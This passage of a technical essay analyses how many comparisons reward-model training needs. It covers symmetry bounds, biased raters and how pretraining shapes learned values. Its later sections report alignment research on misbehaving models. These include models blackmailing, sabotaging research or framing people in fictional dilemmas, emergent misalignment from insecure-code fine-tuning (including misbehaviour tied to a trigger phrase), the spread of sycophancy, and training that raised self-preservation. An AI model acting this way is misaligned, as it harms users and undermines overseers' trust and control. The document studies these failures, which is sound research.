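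Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, consider n objects at known positions in a d-dimensional space. A person ranks them by their distance from an ideal point that the learner does not know. The number of possible rankings grows roughly as n^(2d), so identifying one takes at least about 2d log₂ n comparisons. For 100 objects in a plane, their formula gives about 12 million possible rankings, so at least 24 comparisons are needed. Without the geometric constraint, any of the 100! orders would be possible, and at least 525 comparisons would be needed.

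Their algorithm adds one object at a time and asks for a comparison only when the positions and earlier answers leave its result open. Averaged over rankings, it needs a small multiple of d log n questions. Random questions are far less efficient because the answers confine the ideal point to a region of the space, and the ranking stays uncertain until the questions include the comparisons that mark that region's edges. For 100 objects in a plane, there are 4,950 pairs, and a random selection must include about 3,500 of them to have an even chance of settling the ranking.

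The result assumes that the learner knows every object's position and, in the basic version, that the answers contain no errors. Both assumptions favour chosen questions. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements force the learner to ask at least n − 1 questions. Jamieson and Nowak also give a version for raters with persistent errors, which finds an approximately correct ranking using on the order of d log² n questions. Requiring an exact ranking also favours chosen questions, because random comparisons can settle the larger differences long before they settle the whole ranking. A reward model that misorders a few near-ties may still be useful.

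Without a known geometry, the learner has to sort. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, count the comparisons needed to rank K answers to one problem. There are K! possible rankings, so the minimum is of order K log K. Drawing pairs at random, with repeats allowed, raises the number to order K² log K. For eight answers, the minimum is 16 comparisons, while seeing all 28 pairs takes about 110 random draws on average.

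Their proof requires more comparisons than necessary, because an exact ranking needs only the seven between neighbours. Collecting those seven takes about 73 draws on average, and the growth rate stays the same. Avoiding repeats matters more, because a developer who never asked the same question twice would need at most 28 comparisons, as long as the answers were reliable. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing each question based on earlier answers restores K log K growth, but this requires raters who answer one question at a time and do not contradict themselves.

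They then multiply the count by the number of problems, as if each ranking had to be recovered separately. A reward model uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns from one can help with others. The product is a fair count for recovering unrelated rankings, but not a general minimum for training a reward model.

Choosing the questions also helps in practice, though the gain is smaller. The system in *ActiveUltraFeedback* collects responses from 30 language models, estimates the quality of each response and how uncertain each estimate is, and picks one pair per prompt for labelling. It matched or beat fixed selection rules with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The best methods chose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and they outperformed standard methods from the theory of choosing comparisons. A large language model supplied the labels, so the reduction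 in labels might be different with human raters.

A developer may also be unable to ask the ideal question, because an agent can compare only trajectories it has managed to produce. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore have the agent explore under randomly perturbed rewards, then choose a batch of the resulting trajectory pairs whose feature differences cover poorly known directions. The same limit applies to text, since the 12 questions in the Hadamard example require pairs of responses with prescribed values of all 4,096 attributes, which nobody may be able to write.

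### How much reward a comparison budget can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much a developer can improve a model's responses with M comparisons. In their mathematical model, the reward of each possible response is an independent draw from one bell curve with standard deviation s. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible. Someone picks the pairs for comparison before knowing the prompt or anything about the rewards. The average gain over the original model is then at most

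s√(2 · min{B, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where B limits how far the trained model may depart from the original one and log is the natural logarithm.

The part that depends on M reflects how many admissible responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of these are admissible for a given prompt. The learner has no information about any other response, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many random draws grows very slowly with M.

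If p is 1% and B is large enough not to matter, the limit is 3.26 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 3.90 for 100,000. Doubling the limit from 3.26 would take about 80 billion comparisons. These numbers depend on the assumption that rewards are independent, which means that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. But reward models are useful because they generalise to new responses.

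The formula nevertheless fits the experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in the gain. This suggests steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons of the same kind. It does not establish a minimum number of comparisons needed to identify the reward function, because a model could reach a given gain without learning why the better responses are better.

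### Rare contexts and biased raters

A bound can also come from the situations in which feedback is weakest. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two possible reward functions that agree except in a set of hard contexts, which make up a fraction α of the total. In those contexts, raters favour one action over another with a probability only ε away from one half. Let γ be the average loss from following the policy that suits the wrong reward function. After n contexts, every learner has an expected loss, under at least one of the two reward functions, of at least

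(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε).

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, κ is about 0.081, and the bound becomes (γ/4) · exp(−0.00081n). The bound is still 44% of its starting value after 1,000 contexts and takes about 2,840 contexts to fall to a tenth. With ε = 0.01, falling to a tenth takes about 288,000 contexts. At ε = 0, κ is zero and the bound stays at γ/4 for every n. The labels in the only contexts that matter are then coin flips, so this is an invariance of the feedback, and no amount of feedback is enough.

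The proof counts randomly drawn contexts, not labels, and a developer who can recognise the hard contexts needs far fewer labels than contexts. Gaikwad gives a method that collects labels only in the hard contexts and takes a majority vote. In the example with ε = 0.1, about 185 labels reduce the expected loss to γ/40, but the developer must still screen about 18,500 contexts to find enough hard ones.

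The paper's definition of the labels makes the two reward functions indistinguishable. The better action under the second reward function is the worse one under the first, but under the second, raters favour the better action with probability 1/2 − ε, so they lean towards the worse one. With two actions, these reversals cancel, and the labels have the same distribution in both cases. No value of n could then separate the reward functions, and the majority vote would fail. The formula gives a useful count only if raters lean towards the better action under both reward functions. Taken literally, the definition reproduces Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, in which a person who pursues a goal behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goal and acts against it.

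More raters do not remove a systematic bias either. Shi and colleagues study a learner that receives a label from each of M sources in every one of T rounds. Each source's answer probabilities may stray from the ideal ones by a total of up to ω over all the rounds. In the worst case, the learner's cumulative shortfall in reward is at least of order

max{√(T/M), ω}.

Ignoring constants, with 10,000 rounds and ω = 50, four sources reduce the first term to 50, and adding more sources cannot lower the bound. Pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can make the shortfall much larger than ω.

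### From predicting choices to identifying values

The symmetry bounds that transfer to comparisons limit how well a particular learner predicts choices in a particular feature space. Accurate prediction does not guarantee that the learner has identified what raters value. Yao and colleagues measure error by averaging ((ŵ − w)·z)² over the comparisons in the dataset, where ŵ is the learned weight vector. An error in the weights adds nothing to this average if it lies in a direction along which the compared responses never differ, as with the tied comparisons of helpfulness and pleasing.

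Bounding the error in the weights themselves also requires, roughly, that the comparisons vary enough in every direction an approximately sparse error could take. A dataset of ordinary responses may not meet this condition. If it doesn't, training a language model on the reward can produce responses that differ in the directions where the comparisons varied too little.

A high lower bound does not show that values are hard to identify. In the Hadamard example, a rotation-invariant head is still guessing after 1,024 comparisons, although 20 of them would usually be enough for a learner with the right assumption. A head might also need very few comparisons if it used different features in which the relevant attribute already stood out.

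All the symmetry bounds also take w to be the function that generates the raters' answers. If raters consistently favour flattering responses, then w includes a weight for flattery. A learner that broke the rotation symmetry and needed only a few dozen comparisons would learn that weight as efficiently as the other weights.

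## Whether a pretrained model still has the symmetries

The bounds for equivariant learners assume that the starting weights favour no target over its transformed copies. Reward models usually start from a language model pretrained to predict human text, so it matters how much of that symmetry remains after pretraining.

### Renaming the vocabulary

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an arbitrary number, which the model uses to look up a list of weights called an embedding. Before training, the embeddings are usually independent random draws from one distribution, and so are the output weights for each token. If "honest" and "dishonest" are single tokens, swapping their embeddings gives equally probable starting weights, so nothing in the untrained model links either word to telling the truth.

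The three conditions that Li and colleagues give for an equivariant learner all hold here. Permuting the embeddings and output weights cancels any renaming of the vocabulary. Gradient descent and Adam apply the same rule to every token's weights, so weights that start out matched stay matched. Independently drawn initial weights have the same distribution in any order. If a developer swaps the two words throughout the training data, a model trained from scratch has the same distribution as before, except with the two words swapped. Renaming is a symmetry even if the model has information about word order, unlike the transformer symmetry that Abbe and Boix-Adserà mention, which reorders the tokens within a text.

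If the comparisons contain neither "honest" nor "dishonest", then by the basic lemma a reward model trained on them from scratch is equally likely to favour the advice "be honest" or "be dishonest". It would also have to learn each related word separately. With 200 words for honesty and dishonesty, each of which might count for or against a response, the model needs at least 200 answers, by the counting argument, to learn which way every word counts.

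### What pretraining breaks and what it leaves

Human text is not symmetric under this renaming. People write "an honest mistake" far more often than "a dishonest mistake". The classifier test that Lawrence and colleagues used on molecules and shapes could measure this asymmetry, using sentences with "honest" and "dishonest" swapped as the transformed data.

Let T be the pretraining text, S the feedback, and A(T, S) the function that results from training on one and then the other. For any renaming g,

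A(gT, gS)∘g = A(T, S), in distribution.

The whole procedure is therefore still symmetric if the renaming applies to both stages. If a developer holds T fixed and renames only the feedback, the symmetry is not guaranteed unless the renaming leaves the distribution of T unchanged. Swapping two tokens that never occur in the pretraining text meets this condition, as would swapping two serial numbers that occur at random in the same contexts, but swapping words that people use to express values almost never meets it.

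Pretraining also gives words with similar uses similar embeddings, so one comparison about "honest" can affect how the model treats "truthful" and "candid". In the ideal case, the 200 unknown signs reduce to one, which represents whether raters favor or oppose honesty.

That last sign remains exactly symmetric in a common design, where the reward model is a pretrained network with a new linear head whose starting weights are zero or equally likely to be positive or negative. If we reverse every choice in the data and the sign of every starting weight in the head, the loss and the gradient for the rest of the network stay the same, while the gradient for the head changes sign. Under gradient descent or Adam, the original and reversed runs therefore differ only in the sign of the head's weights throughout training, and the reversed run ends with the original reward multiplied by −1. This is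 true even if the whole network trains, and regardless of the amount of pretraining.

Such a reward model needs exactly as many comparisons to learn a preference for honesty as to learn the opposite. But the orbit has only two members, so the counting bound requires only one answer. A head on a frozen network also keeps its symmetry under rotations of the features, and that symmetry can require far more comparisons. The mirror argument does not cover methods that adjust the language model's own probabilities, because flipping the sign of some of that model's weights does not reverse the implied reward.

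Some ambiguity can remain even if the model has no symmetries. "Approve of what is true" and "approve of what educated people believe" agree on most text and most feedback, because writers and raters call a statement true when they believe it. The network is probably more likely to learn one rule than the other, since one may be easier to represent or closer to something it already computes, but no symmetry bound predicts which one.

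### How little training can change a model

Results from before the current generation of models suggested that fine-tuning needs much less data than the bounds imply. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta measured how many directions in weight space fine-tuning needs. They reached 90% of a model's full performance at recognising paraphrases by training only 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection spread across the network. In 2023, the LIMA project turned a 65-billion-parameter model into a general assistant using 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs and no preference comparisons. The 2020 experiment still used thousands of labelled pairs, so it doesn't show that 200 labels are enough. But if a few hundred directions are enough, the dimension in a sample bound may be closer to hundreds than to billions.

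Later experiments point the same way. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) used training sets of only 50 demonstrations to raise traits such as cooperation or power-seeking. Across all its methods, which also included prompting and reinforcement learning, 216 of 240 attempts to raise a trait moved it by at least a set minimum.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives more detailed evidence. It uses fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action 22% of the time on average. The table shows how further training changed that rate.

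| Further training data | Approximate size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the assistant declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics and values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Users asking for advice about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

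The advice data contained no situations in which the assistant itself had to act, yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the responses mattered most. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

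In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target blackmail. In a test on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results don't contradict the counting argument, because a demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison. A comparison provides at most one bit, but a response of several hundred words can state a principle, apply it and explain an exception. Pretraining allows a model to use such text. To an untrained model with a randomly renamed vocabulary, the constitution would be a string of arbitrary symbols. The pretrained model still needed information about the target, and Anthropic had written much of it down. The experiments therefore show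 that developers can convey values in fewer examples, but they don't show that a few comparisons would have identified the same values.

A similar qualification applies to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, by training a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents repeatedly scored their attempts on safety benchmarks, so the feedback used to develop a successful method includes those scores as well as the final training data.

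### When the tie breaks the wrong way

A pretrained model that already favours one of two targets may favour the wrong one. Hunter and colleagues describe the best-known example, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues found. Fine-tuning models to write code with security vulnerabilities led them to misbehave on topics unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training data fitted both "write insecure code" and "behave badly", and the models partly learned the second. When the models wrote insecure code only after a trigger phrase, they also misbehaved on other topics only after that phrase.

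The effect requires neither training on code nor a large change to the weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments that produced it by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, in one case using a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row, so training a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix this way involves 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The low dimension of fine-tuning therefore doesn't prevent it from altering behaviour across many subjects.

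*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The experimenters then shifted the fine-tuned model's internal activity along the direction that corresponded to honesty in the original model. The honesty score rose to 79.4%, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 24.2%. The direction for honesty had apparently survived the fine-tuning. In terms of the 200 words, pretraining had grouped the words correctly, and the financial data had pushed the whole group the wrong way.

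How far a trait spreads follows a fairly regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the same behaviour in others. They converted each rate to a probit score, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain),

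where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As an illustration, take a line with slope β = 0.5 on which 50% unsafe medical answers go with 20% unsafe answers about home repairs. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the home repair rate rises to about 37%.

For each pair of domains, models from different families fell close to the same line. Predicting one model's behaviour from that of the other four worked well for sycophancy, with a median R² of 0.94, and less well for unsafe advice, with a median of 0.67. Some models departed from the common slope. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

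In the proofs for random starting weights, the choice of penalty can decide which symmetries a learner has. In the pretrained models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, it made little difference to how far unsafe behaviour spread. In the model they examined most closely, changing the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or the size of the adapters moved the slope by at most 0.13, whereas restricting training to the last three layers reduced it by a median of 0.28. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the behaviour appeared in new domains about as often as in the training domain. A developer whose feedback mistakenly rewards flattery on legal questions should therefore expect the model to flatter users on financial questions too.

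Training a desirable trait can have unwanted effects. When Hunter and colleagues trained models to be more cooperative, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.84 on a standardised scale and punitiveness rose by 0.62. Training models to follow rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57. Averaged over all the other traits, the unintended change was typically about a quarter as large as the intended one. They ran each combination only once, so individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

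Training can also generalize too narrowly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, report that after training on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

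They attribute the original problem to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chats, without the software tools that agents use. When a situation looked different, the model fell back on behaving like an AI in a dramatic story, as its pretraining text would suggest. Two findings support this explanation. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to the training chats made behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The names would have been interchangeable to an untrained model, whereas training had associated good behaviour with one of them.

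Emergent misalignment and narrow alignment training are opposite errors in how far a model extends a lesson beyond the situations in its training data. The model's existing tendencies determine how far the lesson extends. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a partial rule for predicting this. In experiments with four behaviours and two models, a behaviour spread less the further its training context was from the model's default persona (its usual character). The contexts were fixed instructions at the start of a conversation, and it is unknown whether the rule applies to other contexts.

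### Where the preference comes from

Much of the preference exists before fine-tuning starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned their answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad misalignment, but found no strong example.

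One explanation is the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah. As Hunter and colleagues describe it, this model holds that pretraining teaches a model a range of characters, and that later training shifts the probabilities among them. Anthropic similarly argues that its assistants behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to instil this. On this account, insecure code is evidence about the sort of character that would write it. But the effects that Hunter and colleagues measured also depended on the training method. The changes from demonstrations correlated at 0.71 with those in other models trained the same way, but at only 0.42 with those from reinforcement learning. Two of the three models shared a pretraining run, which may have raised the first figure. If every training method caused the same shift among characters, we would not expect so large a difference.

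Pretrained models also differ in the values they reflect. Christian and colleagues traced the difference between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma to the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to individual words, before any preference training. When the reward models scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the top ten answers for those built on Gemma included on average five words about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. For those built on Llama, the averages were 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom. If there is one intended ranking of these values, at least one of the two families starts with a preference that differs from it.

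### What a strong prior costs

Breaking the symmetry helps only if it gives the intended target a higher probability than a uniform prior would. Suppose there are about a million possible targets, and each error-free answer rules out half of the remaining probability. With a uniform prior, the learner needs 20 answers to identify the target. If pretraining gives the intended target a probability of 1/8, the learner needs three, but if pretraining gives it a probability of one in a billion, the learner needs 30.

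The calculation assumes that the answers distinguish all the targets. When two targets agree on every answer, feedback doesn't change their relative odds from pretraining, though the model may score perfectly on a test made of similar comparisons.

Developers who start from a pretrained model thus need fewer comparisons, but the outcome depends more on a preference among targets that their feedback never tested. For many targets this is probably a good trade. Human text contains a great deal about what people value, and an untrained learner would have no basis for extending a lesson about honesty from one word to another. But a low label count then partly reflects how much the developer has left to pretraining, and doesn't by itself show whether pretraining supplied the intended answer.

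### Measuring the symmetry that remains

A researcher could measure this preference in labels by fine-tuning the same pretrained model separately on feedback for a target and on feedback for a transformed copy of it, then comparing how many labels the model needs to learn each. A difference would show which target pretraining favours and by how much, while no difference would be consistent with a surviving symmetry.

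Accuracy and flattery are a useful pair of features to test. The researcher would collect pairs of responses in which one is more accurate and the other more flattering, then label them by rule instead of asking raters, always preferring the more accurate response in one dataset and the more flattering response in the other. Both datasets would also include the same ordinary comparisons, in which the better response is clear for other reasons and the two features are balanced. Training runs would use 1, 2, 4 and so on up to several thousand of the conflicting pairs, with many random seeds at each size, because equivariance is a statement about distributions. The researcher would then measure how many conflicting pairs the model needs before it gets, say, 75% of new ones right under the rule it was trained on.

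Both datasets need the ordinary comparisons. Without them, the second dataset would be the first with every choice reversed, and a reward model with a new, symmetrically initialised head would need the same number of labels for both. This would follow from the head's mirror symmetry, whatever the model had learned in pretraining. With the same ordinary comparisons in both datasets, the model already tends to score good responses higher, and the experiment measures whether accuracy or flattery fits that scoring better.

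If a model needs 16 conflicting pairs to learn accuracy and 256 to learn flattery, pretraining favours accuracy, the intended target, and bounds that assume a neutral learner overstate the labels needed. If the numbers were reversed, the bounds would understate the labels needed, which is the more dangerous error. Runs with no conflicting pairs would show which target the model favours when the labels fit both. Repeating the experiment on Llama, Gemma and other base models would show whether they favour the same one.

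Swapping two words is a stricter control, because the untrained model is exactly symmetric under the swap. The researcher would swap "honest" and "dishonest" throughout the training and test comparisons, then train a pretrained model and a copy with random weights on the original and swapped data. The random copy should need the same number of labels for both versions, so any gap in the pretrained model must come from pretraining. Part of the gap could reflect bad grammar, since "an honest answer" becomes "an dishonest answer". Swapping two words irrelevant to the target, such as "orange" and "banana", would show how much difference the grammar makes.

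Hunter and colleagues have already run something close to this experiment, but with only one number of demonstrations. For each of seven traits, they trained models on demonstrations of a high level and, separately, of a low level. Varying the number of demonstrations would show how many each direction requires.

The method works only if someone can write examples on which the two targets differ. To test "true" against "what educated people believe", a researcher could use factual questions that most educated people get wrong. If nobody has thought of a difference, nobody can build the second dataset to train on.
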